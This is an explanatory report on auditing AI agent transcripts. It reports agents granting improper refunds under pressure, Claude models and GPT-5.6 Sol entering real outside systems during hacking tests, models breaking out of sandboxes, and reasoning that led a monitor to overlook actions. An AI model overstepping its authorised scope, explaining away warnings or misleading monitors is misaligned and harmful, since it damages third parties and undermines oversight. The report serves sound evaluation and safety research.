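The disagreement between the two teams also affects the Princeton results reported earlier, which use the 26 tasks that Cuadron and colleagues cleared. Kirgis and colleagues consider five of those 26 faulty. An agent that failed all five every time could score at most 81%, and the best agents score close to that. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.1%, so it must sometimes pass at least one of the five, but some of the agents' remaining failures may still be due to faulty tasks. Sierra released corrected tasks in March 2026 and marked the original version as outdated, so a buyer given a tau-bench score should ask which version it comes from.

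### Agents that customers can talk into breaking policy

Even on sound tasks, agents with similar scores can fail in very different ways. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer is told to press the agent for something the policy forbids. Kirgis and colleagues used an LLM judge to find every run in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. A violation counted only if it followed the customer's pressure and gave the customer what they had asked for.

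Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. This is possible because pass^5 scores all failures the same. An agent that wrongly rejects a valid request gets the same zero as one that pays an invalid claim.

The comparison covers only 13 tasks and two old models, so the exact ratio isn't reliable. The difference still matters to an airline, because customers who learn that persistence works will try it more often. Improper refunds could then become much more common than in the test, where only some customers push.

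### Scoring how much harm a failure does

Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give a zero both to an agent that leaves the answer blank and to one that leaks a customer's credit card details. Some agents in their study booked flights with the wrong card. A customer loses a little time to a blank answer but may need weeks to sort out a payment on the wrong card.

Rabanser and colleagues give the example of two agents that manage files, each with 80% accuracy. One occasionally misnames a folder. The other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive and once overwritten a configuration file that took engineers hours to rebuild.

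To measure this difference, they borrow a formula from safety engineering:

risk = violation rate × average severity of the violations

safety score = 1 − risk

The violation rate is the share of runs in which the agent broke at least one rule. Violations are weighted by severity, with 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1.0 for high. If a run contains several violations, only the most serious counts.

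Suppose an agent breaks a rule in ten of 100 runs, with six low violations, three medium and one high. The average severity is (6 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1.0) / 10, or 0.4. The risk is the violation rate times the average severity, 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04, so the safety score is 0.96. Another agent has only four violations in 100 runs, all of them high. Its risk is 0.04 × 1.0, so it also scores 0.96. Few buyers would consider these two agents equally safe, so buyers should ask for the violation rate and the severity separately.

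The weights also depend on how an LLM judge, GPT-4o, rates each error on a scale from 0 to 10. Ratings from 1.5 to 5.5 count as low, those up to 8 as medium and anything above 8 as high. But the judge's instructions describe 6 to 8 as "high" and list exposure of personal data in that range, so the formula would normally treat a privacy breach as medium. Sending Dana Holt's itinerary to a stranger would then count the same as two minor errors.

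On the airline tasks, the judge looked for unauthorized changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks, exposed personal data and agents that gave in to pressure. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and high-severity violations were rare.

In an earlier version of Princeton's leaderboard, the share of runs without a violation ranged from 67% to 99% across 13 agents. More accurate agents generally followed the rules more often. However, one agent with an accuracy of 59.2% had no violation in 92% of its runs, while another with an accuracy of 72.3% had none in 86%. Over 100 requests, the second agent would get about 13 more right than the first but break a rule in about six more.

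The leaderboard's severity figures are harder to interpret. They imply an average weight between 0.5 and 0.75, which is medium or worse, but the revised paper describes most violations as low to moderate. The figures for the best agents also rest on very few cases. Running 26 tasks five times gives 130 runs, so the average for an agent with a 99% compliance rate covers only one or two violations.

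Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely in 99% of runs and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1% would have a safety score of 0.99. If that score were averaged equally with consistency, predictability and robustness, the catastrophic runs would lower the overall score by only 0.0025. They recommend treating safety as a hard constraint, so that gains in other measures can't make up for a decline in safety. That is the right approach, but 0.99 would also look excellent as a separate safety score, so a list of the serious violations is still needed.

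### Where web agents lose the task

Agents can also fail at different stages of a task. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) built ten websites and 1,800 tasks in which the agent must find a particular item and then act on it, such as finding a colleague's message and adding an emoji. The websites record each meaningful step, such as opening an item or applying a filter, so the researchers could check separately whether the agent found the right item and whether it completed the action.

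| Agent | Success rate | Found the right item | Completed the action after finding it | Average clicks and other steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% | 18.9 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% | 28.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% | 35.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.3% | 91.0% | 93.7% | 14.3 |

The three small agents have nearly the same success rate. UI-TARS finds the right item more often than GUI-Owl but is more likely to get the action wrong afterwards. Fara takes about half as many steps as UI-TARS and sees less of the relevant information.

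These differences are real but modest. Out of 100 tasks, GUI-Owl fails to find the right item in about 57 and gets the action wrong in about 9. UI-TARS fails to find the item in about 51 and gets the action wrong in about 13. Both agents fail mostly at finding the item, so a developer would gain most from improving how either one searches.

For more detail, the researchers compared failing runs with successful runs of the same task. They found the last point at which the two runs in each pair were in the same state and looked at what each agent did next. For most agents, the most common mistake was opening the wrong item. In other cases, the agent acted before it had checked enough or kept browsing after it should have acted.

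For an operator, acting too early is usually worse than browsing too long. An agent that never settles on a booking wastes time but changes nothing, while one that cancels the wrong booking leaves a customer without a flight. A confirmation step before the final action would help with wrong cancellations but not with endless browsing.

Cuadron and colleagues also found that failures are concentrated in actions that change something, which made up only about 14–18% of all steps. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing change cut the odds of passing by 96%, compared with 19% for each extra or missing lookup. This is partly because the grading checks the final database, which a lookup doesn't alter. The finding is a good reason to put safeguards on refunds and cancellations, but it doesn't show that skipping an identity check is harmless.

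### Whether better benchmarks would be enough

Kirgis and colleagues argue that fixing defects in a test, such as faulty answer keys, broken tools and crude scoring, can't replace reading transcripts. They accept that a perfectly built benchmark wouldn't need this kind of checking, but they say nobody can build one, because as tasks get longer and success becomes harder to define, agents will find solutions that the designers didn't foresee.

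Better tests can replace some of the reading of transcripts, because a buyer can learn a lot from a breakdown of failures by type. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which covers 555 tasks in business software, checks separately for wrong actions, forbidden actions and unintended changes to other records. Each of the 16 models it tested failed between 91 and 198 tasks, and none of those failures came from a timeout or an infrastructure fault.

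But the breakdown's main chart can hide forbidden actions, because it gives each failure a single label and "wrong action" takes priority over "forbidden action". If an agent updates the wrong record and also does something forbidden, the chart shows only the wrong action. The overlapping counts, which the benchmark reports separately, are the ones to use when looking for harmful acts.

*SABER* (2026), a coding benchmark that shares its name with the paper by Cuadron and colleagues, also evaluates agents by their actions and the state they leave a project in. It runs them in isolated test environments with simulated network services, which don't fully reproduce the permissions and long-running services of a real company. An agent could pass every check and still do damage through a permission the test didn't include.

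Tests also go out of date. Kirgis and colleagues cite research showing that more than half of a popular set of web tasks changed in some way within a year. As a result, agents that do the job properly can fail against an answer key that was right at launch.

The airline benchmark is a good reason to do both. It was already widely used when the two audits found its faulty tasks by comparing what agents had done with the policy and the answer key. Now that the tasks have been corrected, evaluators will need to read fewer failing runs to get a fair score, but a refusal and a payment on the wrong card will still both score zero.

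## Investigating one run: where it went wrong, why, and whether it would happen again

When an agent pays with the wrong card or deletes a record, someone has to find out what happened in that run. A complete transcript usually shows what the agent did. Finding out why the agent did it, or how likely it is to do it again, is much harder and normally requires rerunning it under controlled conditions.

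### A procedure for one run

The refund to Dana Holt's card is a convenient example because its transcript has only seven entries. The investigator first reconstructs what the agent could see at each step: the instructions, the policy as it stood that day, the available tools and every tool result so far. When a long run outgrows the model's context window, many scaffolds replace the earlier text with a summary. This is called compaction, and the agent loses whatever the summary leaves out.

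The next step is to list every action that changed something outside the conversation. In the refund run, the agent took four such actions. It issued a voucher, withdrew it, refunded the card and sent the email. In a run with 2,000 actions, the investigator can use this list to decide where to read closely. The list should include failed attempts, because they are evidence of what the agent would have done if it could.

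The investigator then compares each of the agent's claims, including those in its reasoning, with the tool result that should support it. In the refund run, this comparison shows that no tool result supports the agent's claim to have verified the customer.

The investigator then looks for the earliest step after which a good outcome was hard to recover. In the refund run, the answer depends on what the investigator wants to know. A safeguard would have stopped the disclosure at entry 6, when the agent sent the itinerary and the disclosure became irreversible. But the run had already gone wrong between entries 2 and 3, when the agent went from reading the reservation to paying out without opening the customer's profile.

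Finally, the investigator resamples by restarting the agent many times from just before that point and counting how often the fault recurs. Suppose the investigator restores the database and the conversation to their state after entry 2 and lets the agent continue from there 20 times. If it skips the identity check in 18 of them, the fault is persistent. If it skips the check once, the original failure was probably bad luck, although a fault in one request out of 20 is still serious. The investigator can then change one thing, such as moving the identity rule to the top of the policy, and run the agent 20 more times. If the skips fall from 18 to two, the rule's position very likely matters.

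All of this has to happen on a test copy that matches the original state. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, rebuilt software repair runs by repeating every recorded command in a fresh environment and comparing the outputs. This worked for 70 of 94 runs. The others typically contained commands that print something different each time, such as a random token. A live booking system changes constantly, so an operator who may want to resample later should save copies of its state during the run.

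Long coding runs are easier to investigate in sections. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) divides them into diagnosis, reproducing the bug, forming a hypothesis and plan, making the first significant edit, and verification. It also compares different agents' attempts at the same bug. In one Django task, two agents reproduced the bug correctly but misunderstood what kind of problem it was, while a third recognised it and made a small fix. Even in failing runs, agents found the right files 72–81% of the time, so finding the right file doesn't show that an agent understood the bug.

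### How well the decisive step can be located

Finding the point where a run went wrong sounds like a matter of careful reading. Shen and colleagues tested this by measuring how an agent's chances changed during its own failed runs. They define V(t) as the probability that the agent passes if it continues from step t with the steps it has left, and estimate it from the share of continuations that pass. The loss at a step is then

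drop at step t = V(t − 1) − V(t)

The decisive step is the one with the largest drop in V, the agent's chance of passing. In a failed run, V ends at zero, so the drops add up to its starting value. If the agent had no chance of passing at the start, no step can have lowered it.

This rules out most tasks. The researchers ran an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It passed 77 tasks every time and failed 28 every time. Only 21 tasks had between two and six passes, and the researchers took 47 failed runs from those. They ran 15,576 continuations, an average of 331 per failed run.

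In one run, the agent had to fix a bug in matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Nine of 32 continuations from after step 5 passed. By step 6 the agent had decided that the fault lay in a different part of the code. It ran a harmless search at that step, and none of the 32 continuations from there passed. Three LLM judges placed the first mistake at step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full. A fourth chose step 49, a test run that passed.

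This pattern was common. The decisive step typically came about 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. The agent was usually reading at that step. An investigator who starts at the first error message and works forward will therefore often miss it.

The four judges, all OpenAI models, named the decisive step in only seven of their 188 answers on failed runs. For 66% of the steps they labelled, the agent's measured chance of success did not drop, though the researchers tested most of these with only 16 continuations on each side and could have missed small drops. GPT-5.5 and o3 gave the same answer for 21 of 57 runs. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra agreed on 52, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because they are closely related models and each also reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs.

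A software engineer and Claude Opus 5.5 both read 40 of the runs under the same rubric. Between them they flagged only one of the ten successful runs, far fewer than the GPT-6 judges did, but they were not clearly better at finding where a run went wrong. The researchers could test ten of the steps the engineer marked, and five of those showed no drop.

Shen and colleagues also examined whether an operator could use this information to abandon a failing run and restart from the beginning. They estimated that restarting at the measured point would raise the success rate from 44% to 57%, while following a judge's label would lower it by three to eight points, partly because judges also interrupt runs that are going well. Of 240 real restarts, 39% passed, compared with an estimated 26% if the agent had continued. The experiment shows that the signal is useful, but it doesn't show that an operator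 can get it with little compute, because finding the restart points took hundreds of continuations per run.

Even this method often can't identify a single decisive step. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chances fell gradually, with no single drop accounting for half the loss. In simulated repeats, the procedure found the same decisive step only 28% of the time and came within three steps of it 47% of the time. The researchers have more confidence in the "point of no return", the earliest step from which the chance of success stays below 15%, at a 95% confidence level. That point depends on the agent and the number of steps remaining, and another agent might recover from the same position. The study also covers only two models from one family, on one kind of task.

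*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly low accuracy for systems in which several agents work together. On a set of failed runs averaging 52 turns, GPT-4o read each run in one go and picked the same step as human annotators in 6.9% of cases, or about two of the 29 test runs. Having GPT-4o examine the steps one at a time doubled the figure to 13.8%, and the paper's own method, which traces late signs of trouble back to the steps they depend on, reached 34.5%.

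They attribute the difficulty to "downstream contamination". An early wrong click may look unremarkable, while the failed recoveries that follow produce obvious errors, so a judge picks one of those errors instead. But the scores measure agreement with people's labels, and Shen and colleagues give reason to doubt that such labels mark causes. An operator should treat any step labelled by a person or a model as a place to start reading and testing.

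A rough test needs far fewer than 331 continuations. The investigator can restart the agent eight times from each of several points, find the two neighbouring points with the largest drop in success rate between them, and test a point halfway between those two. The standard error of the success rate can be about 18 percentage points with eight continuations and about nine with 32, so this test will find a large drop but not a small one. The report should then give a range of steps within which the drop occurred.

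### Anthropic's first explanation of seven runs

After finding where a run went wrong, investigators still need to explain why. In September 2026, Anthropic published an unusually detailed attempt to do this for seven runs it had found in its stored transcripts. In these runs, Claude models working on hacking exercises entered real outside systems without permission, and in some cases took or altered data or published malicious software.

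The prompts told the agents they had no internet access, but a setup error left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic had also turned off the models' usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. The runs involved four models: Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7, an unreleased research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), two of the affected organizations noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them.

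On 30 July, Anthropic first described three of the four incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. It said Claude had apparently attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. The evidence was Claude's written reasoning, which regularly described the internet as simulated.

In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation, conceding that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Better isolation of the tests would have been enough if the models had only been misled, but if they tend to explain away warnings, the same thing could happen wherever heeding a warning would keep an agent from its goal.

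Anthropic had an interest in the answer because it was investigating its own models. It has since given METR broad access to the transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. The September findings are nonetheless less favourable to Anthropic than the July ones.

### Reading the reasoning and asking questions

The most obvious method is to read the agent's stated reasoning next to its actions. Anthropic's limited review of the Opus 4.6 run did this and found that the agent had accidentally made its assigned target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times. Even without a theory of the model's beliefs, an operator can learn from this run that agents need a working way to stop.

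A transcript is much weaker evidence of what a model believed than of what it did, because models don't always write down everything that influences them. To check Mythos 5's stated belief against the evidence, Anthropic showed each tool result from the run to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The fresh copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the run, Mythos 5 had clearly classified only about 1% that way and had described 72% as part of the simulation.

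This is strong evidence that Mythos 5 could recognise the signs and that something in the run kept it from doing so. Part of the gap may have been reasonable, though, because the prompt had told the agent that it had no internet access, and the fresh copies lacked that information. For the research model, Anthropic looked only at the period when that model was testing whether the internet was real. The gap was smaller, at 66% for fresh copies against 31% in the run.

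Another method is to stop the transcript, insert a question from a person and sample the model's answers. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to its harmful plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to about 88% of answers. By action 250 of 1,881, the share had fallen to about 15%, and later it was near zero. After one compaction, it jumped to about 40%. No new evidence about the outside world explains that jump, so the answers evidently depended a lot on what was in the context window.

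The wording of a question also affected the answers. Mythos 5 acknowledged potential harm 13% of the time in general, but 27% when told that the operators would not read the answer. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of answers that it had authorization to access the real company's system. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that it had none. That may be an admission, but the second question strongly hints at the right answer. An investigator should ask the same thing in several ways and not assume that the most incriminating reply is the true one.

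### Changing the evidence and running the agent again

Anthropic edited the transcripts, let the models continue from the edited versions, and used an LLM to grade what they did. This method, called resampling, doesn't depend on a model's explanation of its own behavior. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Behaviour counted | Without the change | With the change |
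|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the systems were real | Acted outside the test environment | about 45% | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems were in scope, just before the next step | Stopped | 0% | 90% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped | 0% | 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | Acted against the target | 69% | 67% |
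| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target's system forbidding access | Acted against the target | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note forbidding access | Acted against the target | 69% | 0% |
| Research model | A fictitious name in place of the real company's | Stopped within ten turns | 5.5% | 0% |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | Stopped within ten turns | 5.5% | 100% |

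The signs that the target was real raised the share of continuations in which Mythos 5 noted that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but Mythos 5 attacked at about the same rate. This is the best evidence against the July explanation, because a model that attacked only out of a mistaken belief should have attacked less often as that belief weakened. However, when the edited output stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated host.

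Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. Its reasoning already described the target as a real company, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real therefore made no difference. The model mostly held back when something in the transcript contradicted its assumption, so clear limits in the original prompt might well have prevented this incident. With Mythos 5, a reminder lost much of its effect within three turns, so an operator would need to repeat it or, better, block the action.

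Resampling has its own weaknesses. The edited transcripts already contain many steps of bad behaviour, which a model may continue partly because the pattern is there. In the longer continuations, another Claude model simulated the tool results, which may not have resembled real ones. The measured rates apply only to those starting points, not to the task as a whole.

### The model that stopped

The research model eventually recognised a real company's name, declared the system out of scope and ended its attack. When Anthropic replayed the run from the same point, the model backed off within ten turns in only 5.5% of continuations, so the original transcript is too reassuring when read on its own.

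Anthropic points out that a low chance of stopping at each point can add up. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every stretch of ten turns, it would stop within 100 turns about 43% of the time. If the same misreading carried over from one stretch to the next, the model might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Replaying the run only a few times could have missed this behaviour. If the true rate is 5.5%, there is a 57% chance that ten continuations will contain no stops, and an investigator would need 53 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. So if a harmful act doesn't recur in ten resamples, that doesn't show it was a freak event.

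A small change to the instructions had a much larger effect. Anthropic told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then quit every time within four turns of finding its original target offline. When Anthropic started from a later point, when the model was already debating whether its environment was real, the model quit within ten turns in 40% of continuations. Together with the Opus 4.6 run, this suggests that giving an agent a way out early can prevent some of this behaviour.

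### Looking inside the model

Anthropic also examined activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into written descriptions. Another measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word.

Anthropic looked at 234 Mythos 5 actions whose accompanying reasoning called the environment simulated. In 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, although no such doubt appeared in the text. The other tool found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences calling the environment simulated, slightly more than the 8.2% in comparable sentences.

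These results are weak, and Anthropic considers them inconclusive on their own. The autoencoder's descriptions can contain made-up details, and some have an innocent reading. For example, "building a justification for continuing" may only describe an answer in which the model argues that its environment is simulated. A customer who rents a model also can't normally repeat the results, because they have no access to its activations.

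Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is surprising, given that the July explanation failed by relying on written reasoning. Resampling seems a better guide to what would have changed an agent's behaviour, since it counts actions. Anthropic partly agrees, as it has the most confidence in comparisons between versions of a transcript, which are less sensitive to the LLM grader's errors.

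Stated reasoning can mislead automated reviewers too. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, apparently because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. The effect was reversed for the research model, where the monitor flagged nothing without the reasoning. An investigator should therefore read the actions alone first, then again with the agent's explanations.

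### Testing whether newer models would do the same

To measure how often such behaviour occurs, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could not be solved using only the permitted systems. An automated auditor ran the simulation and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

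The fall from about 80% to about 30% is large enough to be good evidence that the newer models behave better in this exercise. The rates themselves are much less informative, because the auditor's efforts probably pushed them up and nobody knows how often real work presents an agent with an impossible task and unclear limits. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly described some part of the situation as fake.

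The improvement was not uniform. In software and data tasks that an agent could finish only by probing or breaking out of its isolated environment, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its released models across these simulations, but the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs. When Anthropic had newer models continue the research model's transcript from just before it attacked neighbouring systems, Opus 5 held back less often than the research model had.

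Even with access to the training process, Anthropic could not find a single root cause. A likely contributor was the omission of training exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. An earlier version of Mythos 5 had trained on them, but Anthropic released a version that had not, partly because staff found it more usable. In a later experiment, a version trained on a broader set of such exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. An investigator with only a transcript could not have discovered any of this.

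### The UK AI Security Institute's replay

AISI had a similar incident in its own testing between 25 and 28 July 2026. It had run one hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs it found a total of 19 actions that went outside the limits of the test and were directed at real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

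AISI was more cautious than Anthropic had been in saying what the agents believed. In August, AISI's researchers were not yet sure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it thought the scenario was fictional, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and ran models through it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they observed how the models acted and reasoned, and separately asked them what the exercise allowed. As in the original incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people.

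That is hard to explain as an honest mistake, and it fits Anthropic's finding that acknowledging possible harm did little to restrain Mythos 5. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, so a buyer can't avoid it just by choosing another provider.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems the safer rule, because models can be wrong about where they are, as Anthropic's incidents showed, and an agent that attacks whenever it concludes that nothing is real is safe only if it gets that judgement right every time. The rule will sometimes count against a model that would have behaved well outside the test. A developer might also object that an attack inside a simulation is harmless, and that a model which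 correctly recognises a simulation has done nothing wrong. This objection has some merit, since people also behave differently in a game.

The same uncertainty applies to good behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models did better. Better training could explain it, and so could greater awareness of being in a test. Anthropic's experiment with the added exercises supports the training explanation, but it measured the effect in simulations too, so it doesn't settle the question.

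### What a single run can prove

A harmful run proves that this model, with these tools, permissions and instructions, can do what it did. If the act is serious, that is reason enough to block it. For example, if an agent has entered a stranger's system, the operator doesn't need to know how often it would do so again before closing the connection.

A single run doesn't show how often the failure happens, especially since people usually investigate a run because it went badly. They also need to know how many comparable runs went well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 exceeded its limits in nine of AISI's 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate for that exercise could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. In Anthropic's simulation, which had a different setup and definition of harm, the figure was 82%. Neither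 figure is an estimate of the rate in ordinary office work.

A single transcript also does not establish why a run went wrong. Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and the research model all entered real systems during hacking exercises, but the same warnings had little effect on one model and a large effect on another. Anthropic could tell these cases apart only by changing the evidence and rerunning the models.

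Inferring an agent's disposition, meaning how it tends to behave across many situations, is harder still. Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew to be real, which could suggest a general disregard for other people's property, yet it stopped every time an operator's note forbade access. Good behaviour can mislead too. The research model left a real company alone, which proves that it could stop, but an auditor who saw only that transcript could not have known that it usually carried on.

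## Searching thousands of transcripts without losing the rare one

An investigator can only examine a harmful run after someone has found it. If an airline's agent handles 10,000 requests a day, the airline will store about 300,000 transcripts a month, far more than its staff can read. It has to choose some to read, search them all with software, or do both.

### What a small sample can miss

If one run in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who reads 50 runs at random has a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.999^50) of finding at least one harmful run. The reviewer would have to read about 3,000 runs to raise that chance to 95%.

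Fifty clean runs are weak evidence that an agent is safe. By the statistical "rule of three", if n randomly chosen runs include no harmful ones, the true rate of harmful runs is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For fifty runs, that limit is about 6%. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives the rate p at which n clean runs in a row would still have a 5% chance of happening, and the answer is roughly 3/n.

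Fifty clean runs are therefore consistent with a harmful-run rate of up to 6%, and 300 clean runs with a rate of up to 1%. For the airline, 1% would be 100 harmful runs a day. If the reviewer finds one harmful run among the 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

The rule holds only if the runs are independent. If the 300 transcripts are ten runs of each of 30 tasks, and the agent handles each task much the same way every time, the sample gives little more information than 30 runs would, and the limit rises to nearly 10%.

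### Choosing which runs to read

A reviewer can pick runs at random, by risk or by outcome. Picking by risk means reading the runs where harm is most likely or would be most serious, such as those where the agent moved money. For picking by outcome, which uses the score, Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at passes that took suspiciously few steps, tasks whose results vary between attempts, runs that only just passed or failed, and cases where an agent solved the hard tasks but failed the easy ones.

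Suppose 500 of the airline's 10,000 daily runs involve a payment or a message to a new address. Ten runs are harmful, and eight of those are among the 500. A reviewer who reads 50 runs picked at random from all 10,000 has about a 5% chance of finding a harmful one. Picking the 50 at random from the risky 500 raises that chance to 57%.

| How the reviewer picks runs | Most useful for | Does it give the overall rate of harm? |
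|---|---|---|
| At random | Estimating how common a fault is | Yes |
| By risk | Finding serious faults quickly | No, only the rate among risky runs |
| By outcome | Finding shortcuts in passes and broken tools in failures | No, only the rate among the runs with that outcome |

A reviewer can get both benefits by sampling every group at a known rate and weighting the results. Suppose the reviewer reads 100 of the 500 risky runs and finds two harmful ones, then reads 200 of the other 9,500 and finds none. Each risky run in the sample represents five, so the estimate is ten harmful runs. Applying the 2% rate to all 10,000 runs would have given 200. But finding no harmful runs in the sample of 200 is still consistent with a rate of up to 1.5% in the larger group, which could therefore contain another 140 or so.

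Picking only failed runs would have missed the refund to Dana Holt, because that run passed. Dubois and colleagues also suggest reading just the beginning and end of some transcripts to get through more of them. This catches some faults, but it would miss the skipped identity check in the refund run.

### Building a judge for one question

LLM judges can read far more transcripts than people can. Kirgis and colleagues' procedure for using them begins with choosing the question. They want evaluators to decide first what the answer is for, and to move away from open-ended questions such as "did the agent cheat?" Someone searching for runs in which an agent deleted a database may need only a few confirmed cases and can easily check each flag by hand, so the judge should flag anything doubtful. Someone measuring whether agents succeed more often when they test their work has to control false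 alarms as well as misses, because both can bias the result.

The evaluator then checks that the record is complete enough to answer the question. For the refund run, a judge needs the airline's policy and every lookup the agent made.

The evaluator next writes a rubric. Kirgis and colleagues describe this process as a funnel, in which the evaluator starts with a general question, reads example transcripts to see what could confuse a judge, and gradually turns the question into a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. For the airline, the question might start as "did the agent verify the customer?" In some transcripts, the agent will claim to have verified the customer without doing a lookup, and in others it will do the lookup after the refund. The finished rubric might therefore require a tool result that contains the date of birth, a match with what the customer gave, and no refund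 before the match.

People then label some transcripts from each category, and the evaluator compares their labels with the judge's. This selection should exclude transcripts used to write the rubric, since a rubric adjusted to fit certain examples will do well on them. The two usual measures are recall, the share of true cases that the judge flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are right.

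Finally, the evaluator uses the labels to compare how common the behaviour is among passing and failing runs. If shortcuts appear almost entirely in failing runs, they haven't inflated the score much. If a rubric meant to detect causes of failure flags passing runs more often than failing ones, the rubric or the benchmark may be faulty. To measure how strongly a behaviour is linked to success, the evaluator can divide the pass rate of runs with it by the pass rate of runs without it. A ratio of 1.5 means that runs with the behaviour pass one and a half times as often as runs without it, but it doesn't show that the behaviour was the cause.

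*Seven Simple Steps*, the guide by Dubois and colleagues, describes a similar process. Its steps are to define the purpose, organise the logs, explore them, refine the question, develop the judge, validate it and use the results. The two papers share four authors, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The main difference is that, in the guide, the evaluator settles the exact question only after reading some transcripts, which is sensible because the important faults are often ones nobody expected.

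The guide also says a judge should explain its reasoning before it gives a verdict and cite the relevant lines, because judges sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript. An "other" category can reveal faults the rubric didn't anticipate. Changing the model behind the judge means validating it again, even if the rubric stays the same.

Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the steps by looking for refusals in hacking exercises. They first searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but some agents refused without using them. They then built an LLM judge, which at first sometimes carried on with the hacking exercise instead of grading it. After they clarified the instructions, the judge scored 0.998 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

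That result is excellent, but refusals are relatively easy to recognise, and a judge that finds them reliably may do much worse at detecting a skipped identity check. The researchers also broadened their definition of an indirect refusal after reviewing the validation results, then tested the new definition on the same validation set. The standard set by Kirgis and colleagues would have required new transcripts for testing the revised rubric.

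### How a good judge can be wrong in most of its flags

Suppose a judge has 95% sensitivity (also called recall) and 99% specificity, meaning it leaves 99% of harmless runs unflagged. It reads 100,000 runs, of which one in 1,000 is harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless runs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

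Only 95 of the 1,094 flags, about 9%, are correct. The judge is rarely wrong about a run, but there are so many harmless runs that its false alarms far outnumber the real cases.

It is still very useful because the flagged runs include 95 of the 100 harmful ones and, at ten minutes per transcript, would take about 180 hours to read, compared with nearly 17,000 for all the runs. The 9% becomes a problem if someone treats every flag as a confirmed harmful run, for example by reporting 1,094 harmful runs or automatically suspending the agent after each flag.

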